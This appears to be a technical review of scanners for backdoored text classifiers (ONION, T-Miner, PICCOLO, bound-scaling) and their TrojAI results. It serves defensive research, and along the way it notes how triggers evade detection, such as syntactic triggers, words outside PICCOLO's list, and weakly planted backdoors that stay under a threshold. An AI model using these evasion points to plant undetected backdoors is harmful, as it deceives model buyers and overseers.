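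They also attacked classifiers trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one clean model label 99.43% of the pairs in the "follows" class as contradictions. Few planted triggers do better, so a success rate near 100% isn't proof of a backdoor.

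Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label. The same word also lowered the accuracy of a third model, which they hadn't used in the search, from 90.9% to 0.5% on those pairs. A natural trigger like this probably works on most models trained on the same data, whereas a planted trigger should work only on the poisoned one. Trying the trigger on another model would therefore be a good test, but it requires a second, trustworthy model for the same task.

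UAT gives a backdoor scanner no rule for telling natural triggers from planted ones. Wallace and colleagues found that searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, and concluded that many effective triggers exist. In a backdoored model, the search could therefore stop at a natural trigger and never find the attacker's.

### ONION: deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, left the classifier alone and looked for triggers in the incoming text. Their filter uses GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to compute the text's perplexity, a number that is high when the words are improbable in that order. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity again. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i the perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score is:

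$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A stray "mn" makes a sentence much less probable, so deleting it lowers the perplexity and the word gets a high score. The filter removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender uses clean examples to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy. In one poisoned review containing "will leave frowns on mn more than a few faces", the filter deleted the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

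Qi and colleagues tested the filter on BERT with three datasets: SST-2 film reviews, OffensEval tweets labelled as offensive or not, and AG News articles in four topics. They inserted one trigger word into each SST-2 sentence, three into each tweet and five into each news text, except for the sentence trigger, which they inserted once. The attack success rates before and after filtering were:

| Trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
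|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 38% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 52% |
| Words of medium frequency | 100% → 33% | 100% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Common words | 93% → 39% | 99% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Whole sentence | 100% → 76% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 37% |

Across all experiments, clean accuracy fell by about one point on average. But a third or more of the attacks with rare words still worked, and on two of the three datasets these triggers survived much better than common words did, even though the method looks for words that are out of place.

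For rare-word triggers on SST-2, the filter removed the trigger from 690 of 912 poisoned sentences, and the attack still succeeded on 18% of those. It always succeeded on the other 222, however many normal words the filter had deleted. Most of the remaining 38% success rate therefore came from triggers that the filter had missed.

Whole-sentence triggers are harder to filter out because each word fits its neighbours. Deleting one or two words leaves a fragment that may still set off the backdoor. Qi and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran the filter over the poisoned SST-2 training data before training BERT. The success rate of rare-word triggers fell from 100% to 13%, but that of an inserted sentence fell by only 3 points, because the model learned to respond to the leftover words instead.

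Triggers based on sentence structure are even harder to find. The *Hidden Killer* attack rewrites texts to open with a subordinate clause, producing fluent sentences with no trigger word to delete. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) explains that changes in perplexity no longer reveal such triggers.

Long texts are a problem too. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed to defend classifiers of IMDB film reviews, which are much longer than SST-2 sentences. This is probably partly because perplexity averages over words, so a stray word changes it less in a longer text. Suppose the stray word adds 12 to the sum of the words' negative log-probabilities. In a 20-word sentence, this raises the average by 0.6 and multiplies the perplexity by 1.8. In a 240-word review, it raises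 the average by 0.05 and multiplies the perplexity by only 1.05. Longer texts also take more time, since GPT-2 has to run once for every word. In the same paper's tests, ONION took an average of 1.52 seconds per text, about three times as long as the paper's own filter.

ONION doesn't search for a trigger, so it avoids all the obstacles to trigger inversion, but this also means a buyer can't use it to check whether a model has a backdoor.

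### T-Miner: training a generator to produce the trigger

Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) returned to scanning the model itself in *T-Miner*. They trained a generator network to rewrite texts of one class so that the suspect classifier would assign them to another. If the classifier has a backdoor, the easiest change is to insert the trigger, so the generator should learn to do that.

T-Miner needs no clean examples. It trains the generator on nonsense, strings of 15 words drawn at random from the classifier's vocabulary. The generator first learns to reproduce 100,000 of these strings. It then trains on 5,000 more, labelled by the suspect classifier, to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

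$$L_G = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{div} L_{div}$$

The reconstruction loss L_R keeps the rewriting small by penalising changes to the input. The classification loss L_C is low when the classifier assigns the rewritten text to the target class. To compute L_C, the generator passes the classifier its probabilities for every word instead of a single choice, so that the gradient can reach the generator. Training also minimises the diversity loss L_div, which measures how much the inserted words vary within a batch. Without it, the generator could find a different change for each text instead of a trigger that works on all of them. When Azizi and colleagues removed the diversity loss, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

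After training, the generator rewrites 1,000 more nonsense strings, and T-Miner collects the words that appear in the output but not in the input. These are real words again, so the scan doesn't end with a meaningless blend. Because the generator's first choice is sometimes wrong, T-Miner also makes variants of each phrase by replacing one word at a time with the generator's five most probable words for that position. It then inserts each phrase into 200 nonsense texts and keeps the phrases that change the classification of at least 60% of the texts.

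Some of the surviving phrases may be natural triggers of the kind that UAT finds. T-Miner separates these from planted triggers using the values in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the output. It generates 1,000 random phrases that the classifier also assigns to the target class, then clusters the hidden values of all the phrases. Natural triggers usually fall in or near the large cluster of random phrases, or form a cluster of their own, while a phrase containing the planted trigger lies apart. If any phrase lies apart, T-Miner reports a backdoor. This test compares phrases within one model, so it needs neither a third class nor a clean reference model.

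Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models across five tasks: restaurant reviews, film reviews, hate speech, news topics and fake news. The triggers were phrases of one to four words. T-Miner detected every backdoored model and raised three false alarms, an accuracy of 99.4% (477 of 480), although the paper gives 98.75%. Without the five-word variants, it missed 25 backdoored models.

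All three false alarms came from the 40 clean restaurant-review models. Strings of class words, such as "delicious gem phenomenal", caused them. "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews, so the classifier had learned it much as it would learn a trigger. The hidden-layer test therefore reduces the problem of class words but doesn't remove it.

T-Miner seldom recovered a whole phrase. With 60 backdoored models for each trigger length, the number of models in which it found a given number of trigger words was:

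| Length of trigger | One word found | Two found | Three found | Four found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 60 | | | |
| Two words | 44 | 16 | | |
| Three words | 40 | 18 | 2 | |
| Four words | 41 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

T-Miner could detect a backdoor from a fragment of its trigger because other words made up for the missing ones. In a restaurant-review model with the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", T-Miner found only "stuffed", but its phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" still changed the model's label for 98% of the nonsense texts. Such a phrase is less useful for catching the attacker or retraining the model, because part of its effect comes from "wonderful".

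Triggers made of common words were harder to find. Azizi and colleagues built 150 models with trigger phrases drawn from the most frequent 5% of words, which required poisoning 25% of the data. T-Miner missed 25 of these models. In 63 of the 125 it detected, it found none of the trigger words and flagged some other phrase. T-Miner flagged few clean models, so these detections probably weren't just luck, but they don't identify the attacker's trigger.

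A scan took about 14 minutes, after 57 minutes of pre-training that the defender can reuse for any model with the same vocabulary. Each run looks for a change from one class to another, so a defender who doesn't know the target has to repeat it for other pairs of classes. A classifier with four classes has 12 ordered pairs.

Most of these models were LSTMs, an older and smaller type of network than BERT, with vocabularies of only 9,000 to 20,000 words. Liu and colleagues later ran T-Miner on the larger models from TrojAI and obtained an ROC-AUC of 0.53. This is the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues argue that the generator would need training text covering the full range of possible triggers, which random strings don't provide for longer phrases. They developed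 a rival scanner, but careless tuning is unlikely to explain a drop from near-perfect detection to chance.

### PICCOLO: searching over words, then measuring the reaction

PICCOLO goes back to gradient descent, but over whole words. Its authors had seen the token search combine "im", "van" and "duty" because nothing forced the pieces to belong together. They therefore gave each unknown word a vector x with one weight for each of about 7,000 common words, and converted it into embeddings by two multiplications:

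$$e = x \, M_{w2t} \, M_{t2e}$$

The matrix M_w2t turns each word into its tokens, and M_t2e turns tokens into embeddings. The longest word on the list has seven tokens, so PICCOLO gives every word seven places and fills the unused ones with a padding token that should have almost no effect. If a single word has a weight of 1, the result is the same as the ordinary lookup. When the search raises the weight of "immensity", the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" rise together, each in its own place. On the example model, this search found the trigger.

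Liu and colleagues found that PICCOLO's accuracy on the test models from the sixth round of TrojAI was 0.907 with whole words and 0.819 with separate tokens. In the fifth round, 357 backdoored models had a trigger containing a word made up of several tokens. GBDA missed 197 of these models, and PICCOLO detected 160 of those 197.

The search still produces a blend, but PICCOLO uses it only to rank likely trigger words. It first tests whether the top words, alone or combined, send the clean sentences to the target class, and reports a backdoor if they do. This test usually fails for long triggers. One TrojAI model had the seven-word trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". None of its words worked well alone or in pairs. The three words "discern belief commentator" did work, but the search had ranked "commentator" only 330th, and the top 330 words form about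 6 million sets of three to test.

PICCOLO therefore has a second test, word discriminativity analysis, which checks whether the classifier's decision depends on the same internal values that record the suspected word's presence. The test doesn't require the word to change any prediction. BERT-style classifiers usually summarise the whole text in one vector, the CLS embedding, and compute the class from that.

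The test has three steps:

1. PICCOLO takes a set of sentences, inserts the suspected word into half of them, and trains a simple linear classifier to tell the halves apart from their CLS embeddings. The weights θ of this classifier show which of the embedding's numbers record that the word is present. With an ordinary BERT model and 500 random words, Liu and colleagues found that such classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on average.
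2. It measures how much each number in the CLS embedding matters to the suspect model's decision. It varies one number across its normal range, holds the others fixed, and records how far the gap between the target class's score and the original class's score moves. If the gap ranges from 0 to 5, the importance of that number is 5. Averaging over many random embeddings gives an importance vector I.
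3. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$d = \theta \cdot I$$

Suppose the embedding had three numbers and θ was (1.0, 0.1, −0.5), so the first number mainly records the word. A model with importance (5.0, 0.4, 0.3) has d = 5.0 + 0.04 − 0.15 = 4.89. A model that relies on the second number, with importance (0.4, 5.0, 0.3), has d = 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.75. PICCOLO reports a backdoor when d is above a threshold.

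The test is based on the idea that poisoning trains the model on a very similar task, telling sentences that contain the trigger's words from sentences that don't. The test can therefore recognise a long trigger from one of its words, which reduces the problem of unknown trigger length in a way that shrinking a patch could not.

Liu and colleagues evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, from three rounds of TrojAI and from two attacks that use sentence structure or synonyms. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA adapted to scanning. The structure and synonym attacks have no fixed trigger to rebuild, so PICCOLO presumably detects them by picking up words that the rewriting tends to introduce, such as "when" and "you" at the start of a subordinate clause.

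The test depends on a threshold that Liu and colleagues set by experiment and describe as the largest value of d for any word in any clean classifier. A defender can only estimate this value from clean models, and words that strongly indicate a class are likely to raise it. For example, "awful" is legitimate evidence in sentiment classification, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it may also miss a weakly planted trigger.

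The word list is a firmer limit, because gradient descent can only change the weights of listed words. PICCOLO can't return a trigger from outside the list, however strongly the model responds to it. The list has 7,000 common English words, so it probably doesn't include "mb", "cf" or the other nonsense tokens that attackers have used since 2020. At best, the search might find a listed word with some of the same effect. Liu and colleagues also published their code, so an attacker could probably look up the list and choose a word that isn't on it.

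## Bound-scaling in 2022: the algorithm step by step

The bound-scaling method of Shen and colleagues (DBS) searches the model's whole vocabulary rather than a word list like PICCOLO's, so in principle it can return any token. It replaces the choice of a token with a set of weights that gradient descent can adjust, then gradually concentrates those weights on one token.

### A weighted mix of every token

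For each position i in the candidate trigger, the search keeps a score w_ij for every token j in the vocabulary. The scores can take any value. A softmax turns them into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{p} \exp(w_{ik})}$$

Here p is the size of the vocabulary. Where the model would normally look up one embedding, the search inserts a mix of all of them, with e(c_j) as the embedding of token c_j:

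$$v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_{ij}\, e(c_j)$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give the mix (0.58, 0.24). The possible mixes form the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the smallest region that contains all the embeddings and the straight line segment between any two of its points.

A real token corresponds to one weight of 1 and zeros everywhere else, but these formulas don't steer the search towards such weights. Shen and colleagues found that plain optimisation may reach a very low loss by putting small weights on all the tokens, which produces a blend that matches none of them, much as GBDA did with "immensity". BERT has 30,522 weights per position and only 768 numbers per embedding, so many different sets of weights produce the same blend. On sentiment models from TrojAI, plain optimisation reached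 extremely low losses for both a clean model and a backdoored one, so the loss couldn't be used to tell them apart.

### An earlier version with short lists

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, had already used softmax weights over a convex hull, in a method called adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC). They wanted to keep classifiers accurate when someone replaces words with synonyms, not to find backdoors. They searched for the most damaging replacements in each sentence and trained the classifier on them. Each word had its own short list of substitutes, and the search mixed only their embeddings.

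Earlier methods searched a ball or a box around each word's embedding. Dong and colleagues chose the convex hull because it contains every substitute with as little unused space as possible. On IMDB reviews, an LSTM trained this way was 79.0% accurate under one synonym attack, compared with 1.0% for a normally trained LSTM.

ASCC also had to deal with mixes that match no word. It uses a penalty on the entropy of the weights:

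$$H(\alpha_i) = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all words have equal weights. For example, it is 0.83 for weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and 1.10 for three equal weights. Dong and colleagues multiplied the entropy penalty by 10. They found that a much stronger penalty made the search concentrate on getting the weights onto one word and miss the most damaging replacements.

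The same search is much harder in backdoor scanning. Shen and colleagues describe ASCC's replacement lists as having around ten words each, but a trigger can contain any token, so their own mixes cover more than 30,000 tokens. The trigger also has to work on all the clean texts at once, whereas ASCC can choose different replacements for each sentence.

The bound-scaling paper adapted ASCC to the full vocabulary and ran it on a backdoored model. The search quickly reached a mix of tokens with a low loss, but the entropy penalty then moved it to real tokens with a high loss. The penalty applies from the first step, whether or not the search is near the trigger. The paper also kept the penalty's weight at 10. The maximum entropy is 2.3 for a list of ten words and 10.3 for BERT's vocabulary, so a weight chosen for short lists may have been too strong here.

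### What temperature does

Bound-scaling has no entropy penalty. It divides the scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p} \exp(w_{ik}/T)}$$

Lowering T magnifies the differences between scores. For three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the weights are:

| Temperature | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
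| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With a full vocabulary, the temperature has to be lower because the leading token shares the weight with more than 30,000 others. If one BERT token scores one point higher than the others, which are all tied, its weight is only 0.0001 at a temperature of 1. The weight rises to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.125 and 0.997 at 0.0625.

A search that started at such a low temperature would return real tokens, but usually the wrong ones. Small changes in the scores would replace one token with another, so the loss would jump. For example, two tokens with scores of 3 and 2.5 have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. If one step of the search swaps their scores, the weights swap too, and the loss jumps from one token's value to the other's. At a temperature of 2, the same step only changes the weights from 0.56 and 0.44 to 0.44 and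 0.56.

Shen and colleagues plotted the loss of a backdoored TrojAI model at a low temperature and found many steep peaks. Most points where a search could get stuck were real tokens with a high loss, so they would not work as triggers. The gradient gives only the local slope, so it does little to help the search leave such a point, just as it can lead UAT to miss a distant token. At a higher temperature, the search can shift weight towards a promising group of tokens before it settles on one.

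### The search loop

The method therefore starts warm and cools down only while the candidate trigger keeps working. Shen and colleagues write this as a constrained problem, where L_inv is the inversion loss and β′ is the bound:

$$\min\; T \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{inv} < \beta'$$

The search doesn't use gradient descent on the temperature. It changes T by a fixed rule, and runs this loop for each suspected target class:

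1. Insert the mixes into the clean texts, compute the average loss toward the suspected class, and use gradient descent to update the scores. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. After every s epochs (passes through the clean texts), compare the loss with β′.
3. If the loss is below the bound, divide the temperature by 2.
4. If it isn't, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to every score.
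5. Whenever each position has all its weight on one token and the loss is below the bound, save those tokens as the best trigger so far.

Suppose the temperature starts at 1 and the search passes its first three checks. The temperature falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The mixes are now closer to real tokens, and at the next check the loss is too high. The temperature rises to 0.625 and the search continues from the altered scores. If the search fails again, multiplying by 5 would give 3.125, which is above the maximum, so the temperature rises only to 2.

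One failure more than cancels two successes, which together only divide the temperature by 4. The paper's prose describes a smaller step back, to the latest temperature that met the bound, which would be 0.25 in this example. In the prose, the search also tries noise first and raises the temperature only if that doesn't help, while in the published pseudocode it does both at once.

The noise is also large. It comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread parameter of 10, while the optimiser, Adam, starts with steps of about 0.5 per score. The noise therefore typically changes a score by about 20 of those steps if 10 is the standard deviation, or about six if it is the variance. Earlier work on simulated annealing, another search method that lowers a temperature over time, showed that restarting can help. Shen and colleagues describe their method as more moderate than a restart,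 but this much noise may erase most of what the search had found.

Shen and colleagues also draw a path on which the search fails twice before finding the trigger. It starts at a high temperature and reaches a mix that is far from the trigger but has a very low loss. This mix passes the check, as does the next one at a medium temperature. At a low temperature, the search reaches a real token with a high loss. It returns to the medium temperature with some noise, cools again and reaches another wrong token. It then returns to the high temperature and cools from a new starting point until it reaches the trigger.

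The first mix on this path passed its check even though it did not lead to the trigger. At a high temperature, the search may reach a low loss with one of the many meaningless mixes. Shen and colleagues call the area around such a mix a false zone, and the low-loss area around the true trigger the optimal zone. Cooling separates the two, because the trigger still works when the mix has become a string of real tokens. In their tests, detection got worse when they removed either the cooling or the backtracking.

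### Settings and the final test

The candidate trigger had 10 positions in all the experiments, so a search on BERT adjusts 305,220 scores. The search ran for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.5 and 20 clean texts per class. The paper doesn't state the bound β′, the starting temperature or the number of epochs between checks, so anyone repeating the search has to choose these values or take them from Shen and colleagues' published code. These choices could change the result considerably. For example, checking every 10 epochs instead of every 50 allows 20 temperature changes instead of four.

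A trigger shorter than ten tokens fits in the ten positions as long as the extra tokens don't interfere with it. For longer triggers, Shen and colleagues found that some of the tokens were often enough to activate the backdoor. But ten free positions can also hold many class words, and UAT's ten-token strings were enough to defeat a clean sentiment classifier.

For sentiment models, Shen and colleagues added a second, clean model to the optimisation to make sure that the search found neutral words. They drew this model at random from the TrojAI collection and don't give a formula for how it enters the loss. A buyer without a trustworthy model for the same task couldn't run this version of the scan.

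The search has to run separately for each suspected target class. This takes a lot of computation for models that label names in a text as people, places or organisations, because they have more classes and the trigger may affect only one of them. For these models, Shen and colleagues ran 20 epochs for every pair of original and target class, then continued with the two most promising pairs.

At the end, the scan takes the trigger t̂ and class ŷ with the lowest loss and makes a single comparison:

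$$\text{report a backdoor if } L_{inv}(\hat t, \hat y) < \beta$$

This threshold β, which determines whether the model counts as backdoored, is separate from the bound β′, which controls the temperature during the search. Shen and colleagues set β for each TrojAI task using a quarter of the training models, whose status they knew, and used 0.3 for two other attacks. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the target class's probability, so a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 74%.

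### Does the trigger always have the lowest loss?

Shen and colleagues base the cooling on the claim that, at every temperature, the true trigger is a global optimum, meaning that nothing has a lower loss. Part of this is certainly right, because the trigger's tokens have the same embeddings at any temperature and therefore the same loss. The softmax can also produce the same mixes at any temperature, since larger or smaller scores can offset the division by T. Cooling moves the search towards real tokens and gives each step a larger effect, but it doesn't change the loss of any mix.

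However, the poisoning objective only makes the trigger's loss low, and something else may have a lower loss. Plain optimisation found mixes with extremely low losses even in a clean model. If a mix has a lower loss than the trigger at one temperature, it has a lower loss at every temperature.

Real tokens can also do better than the trigger's tokens. Li and colleagues backdoored a Flan-T5-small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously". They added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by how far the probability of "negative" still exceeded that of "positive". "Effective" came first, with the smallest average gap, 0.24, while "seriously" came 830th with a gap of 0.80. They report that the whole trigger phrase didn't rank highly among three-token strings either.

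The algorithm can work under a weaker condition than the one Shen and colleagues state. The trigger's loss must be below the bound, and only a few other strings of real tokens can have a loss below it. The second requirement is doubtful for sentiment classifiers, which is presumably why they needed the extra clean model.

### Does a high loss prove a wrong answer?

Shen and colleagues argue that if a backdoor search stops improving while the loss is still high, a better solution must exist elsewhere. The attacker trained the model to have a low loss on triggered texts, so a candidate with a high loss can't be the trigger, and the search should go back and try again. In most optimisation problems, there is no way to tell whether a stalled search has missed a better solution.

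This reasoning assumes there is a trigger to find. In a clean model, or for a class that isn't the target, the search should keep failing at low temperatures and backtracking until the 200 epochs run out. This wastes time but needn't cause a false alarm, since the final loss is high and the scan therefore clears the class.

A worse case is a real trigger whose loss is above the bound. Suppose a trigger gives the target class a probability close to 100% on 18 of 20 texts and 2% on the other two. Its attack success rate is 90%, but those two texts alone bring the average loss to 0.39. A search with a bound of 0.3 would reject this trigger, and a scan with a threshold of 0.3 would report the model as clean. This could happen by accident if a backdoor is weakly planted, or an attacker could cause it deliberately by training the trigger's loss down only to a chosen level.

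### What Neural Cleanse minimises instead

Neural Cleanse also solves a constrained problem, minimising the size of a patch while keeping its success rate above 99%. Both searches tighten one quantity while the candidate works and relax it when the candidate stops working.

Bound-scaling minimises the temperature only to turn mixes of tokens into real tokens. Any string of real tokens is compatible with a low temperature, so a low temperature is not evidence of a backdoor. The final test ignores the temperature and uses the loss of the finished 10-token trigger. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, uses the patch size it minimises as evidence of a backdoor.

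## What bound-scaling detected in the TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues tested bound-scaling mainly on models from TrojAI, a US government programme that funded research teams to build backdoor scanners and made thousands of models to test them on. Shen's group took part. Their scanner correctly classified more than 90% of the test models on each of three text tasks, but it used information that the buyer of a single classifier wouldn't have.

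### How TrojAI made and tested its models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA ran the programme in rounds and published the results on a leaderboard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

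To make the early image models, the testers pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Some models had up to four triggers. A trigger might work only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour. Some triggers were filters that changed the colours of the whole image. In the text models, the trigger was a character, a word or a short phrase. The testers didn't use writing styles or other triggers that change a whole text.

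They also tried to make the models accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a clean model fail. Otherwise, a scanner could mistake a model's ordinary weaknesses for a backdoor. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme.

NIST released only models that met its standards. Many of the rest are in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public collection of leftover models. Some were extras, while others had too low an accuracy or attack success rate. The April 2021 sentiment round had 1,008 models, with 2,106 left over. Removing failed models makes the test cleaner, but it also removes weakly planted backdoors, which are probably harder to detect.

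Each detection round had a public set of training models, whose status the teams knew, and a sealed test set. Most rounds also had a second sealed set, the holdout. Each team sent its scanner as a packaged program to NIST, which ran it on the test models without an internet connection. This kept researchers from examining the test models by hand, but teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might still have tuned their scanners to the test set by trial and error.

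The holdout set was a check on whether repeated submissions had inflated the test scores. In the February 2021 image round, scanners often did better on the training models than on the sealed ones, but they did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so any inflation seems to have been small.

### Official results for images and text

The first official measure was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, applied to the scanner's probabilities. A scanner that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor produces a loss of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a 90% chance, although the verdict is the same. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme switched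 to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

Three teams used trigger inversion, from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International. Their ROC-AUC scores in the rounds of 2020 and 2021 were:

| Round | Training models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 1,000 | 0.91 | | |
| Images, August 2020 | 1,104 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
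| Images, December 2020 | 1,008 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Images, February 2021 | 1,007 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 0.94 | 0.95 | |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 0.94 | 0.79 | |
| Entity recognition, May 2021 | 192 | 0.92 | 0.83 | |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 0.92 | 0.84 | |

The Purdue team scored slightly higher on text than on images, even though text is much harder to search. But the image rounds included whole-image filters, which had no equivalent in the text rounds. The team also used different scanners for images and text, and had another year of experience by the time of the text rounds.

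The number of training models may matter too. Between the two sentiment rounds, that number fell from 1,656 to 48 and Indiana's score fell from 0.95 to 0.79, while Purdue's score didn't change. The rounds may have differed in other ways, but a scanner that learns from labelled examples is likely to be affected more by having fewer of them.

Even image rounds are hard to compare with one another. Reese and colleagues ran scanners submitted to each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's scanners did well on the December 2020 models they were built for and poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some of the Purdue team's later scanners did better on models from other rounds.

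The table lists teams rather than methods, so none of these scores can be attributed specifically to bound-scaling. According to the final report, PICCOLO, the same group's word-based scanner, placed first in rounds 6 and 7 (April and May 2021). The evidence for bound-scaling comes from its inventors' own study.

### Bound-scaling on rounds 6 to 8

Shen and colleagues used models from TrojAI rounds 6, 7 and 8. The sentiment models classify Amazon and IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The entity-recognition models label names in a text, for example as people or places, and the question-answering models mark the answer in a passage. The models had seven architectures, including BERT and GPT-2. Some triggers worked anywhere in the text, and others only in a certain place, such as the first half of a review.

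The researchers ran the scans on their own computer, so this was not a sealed test. They compared bound-scaling with UAT (which replaces one token at a time), ASCC (which mixes embeddings with an entropy penalty) and T-Miner (which trains a generator to produce the trigger). They also adapted two other methods. The semantic-collision search was designed to find unrelated texts that a model judges to be similar. The genetic algorithm starts with many strings of tokens, keeps the most successful ones and varies them. The table gives accuracy on the test models and the average time per scan in seconds:

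| Scanner | Sentiment | Entity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-scaling | 0.954 (202 s) | 0.916 (599 s) | 0.905 (532 s) |
| UAT | 0.854 (251 s) | 0.897 (718 s) | 0.783 (613 s) |
| Semantic collisions | 0.842 (285 s) | 0.692 (789 s) | 0.726 (702 s) |
| ASCC | 0.766 (209 s) | 0.686 (640 s) | 0.695 (563 s) |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.798 (1,736 s) | 0.638 (3,720 s) | 0.667 (4,310 s) |
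| T-Miner | 0.520 (3,076 s) | not tested | not tested |

Bound-scaling misjudged far fewer models than UAT on sentiment (about 22 versus about 70 of 480) and question answering (34 versus 78 of 360). On entity recognition, it misjudged 30 and UAT misjudged 37, a difference that could easily be chance.

UAT might also have done better in its original form. Wallace and colleagues ran the model on the 20 most promising tokens for each position, but Shen and colleagues tested only one. Testing more candidates would have made UAT slower but less dependent on an inaccurate estimate of the loss. PICCOLO is missing from the comparison, although it had won two of the three rounds. Its accuracy of 0.907 on the sentiment test models would have put it second.

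T-Miner did no better than guessing, which agrees with the ROC-AUC of 0.53 that Liu and colleagues measured. Scanning all 480 sentiment test models would have taken T-Miner 17 days, compared with 27 hours for bound-scaling. Shen and colleagues therefore ran T-Miner and the genetic algorithm on only some of the models, so the scores for these two methods are not strictly comparable with the rest.

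The paper gives the total number of models as 1,584 in one place and 1,548 in another. The official training and test sets contain 528 sentiment models, 576 entity-recognition models and 480 question-answering models, which add up to 1,584. The appendix lists only 540 entity-recognition models, which brings the total to 1,548. The study therefore seems to have left out 36 entity-recognition models, 24 of them from the test set, without explanation. If the scanner had misjudged all 24, its accuracy on entity recognition would have been 0.86. The main text also mentions 548 sentiment models from round 5, but the 48 training and 480 test models it lists add up to 528 and match round 6.

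### What cooling and backtracking add

Shen and colleagues report missed backdoors and false alarms separately only in a smaller experiment, in which they removed parts of the method to see what each one contributed. They used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each task. They give the results as precision, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor, and recall, which is another name for the detection rate. Converted into numbers of models, the results are:

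| Version | Sentiment | Entity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19 detected, 0 false alarms | 18 detected, 1 false alarm | 17 detected, 0 false alarms |
| Without cooling | 19 detected, 15 false alarms | 18 detected, 13 false alarms | 18 detected, 14 false alarms |
| Without backtracking | 16 detected, 0 false alarms | 15 detected, 1 false alarm | 14 detected, 0 false alarms |

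The original table labels both its first and third columns "QA", for question answering. The first column is presumably for sentiment, since the paper's other tables start with that task.

Without cooling, the scanner detected just as many backdoors but also flagged 42 of the 60 clean models, so precision fell to about 0.57. These false alarms are consistent with the very low losses that plain optimisation reached even on clean models. Shen and colleagues don't say whether they chose a new threshold for this version, and a stricter one might have removed some of the false alarms.

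Without backtracking, false alarms stayed rare, but recall fell to between 0.70 and 0.80. Over the three tasks, the full method detected 54 of the 60 backdoored models, compared with 45 without backtracking. The difference was three models on each task, which would mean little if it had appeared on only one.

The full method raised one false alarm in 60 clean models, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

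### What the scanner was given

Shen and colleagues set the threshold using a quarter of the training models, which for sentiment was only 12 models, about half of them presumably clean. A threshold based on so few examples could hardly have worked on 480 test models unless clean and backdoored models had quite different losses. But all of these models came from the same programme. The researchers also set a new threshold for each task, so their results don't show that one threshold works for different kinds of classifier.

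On question answering, accuracy fell from 0.975 on the training models to 0.905 on the test models. The training score is slightly inflated because it includes the models used to set the threshold. But the accuracy of the other four scanners tested here also fell by 10 to 11 points, so the test models were probably harder.

On sentiment, the scanner also used the second, clean model to keep class words out of the search. Shen and colleagues don't report results without that model, so the number of false alarms it prevented is unknown. The 0.954 accuracy on sentiment therefore applies to a scanner with a trusted model to compare against. The paper doesn't make clear whether the competing scanners also had one.

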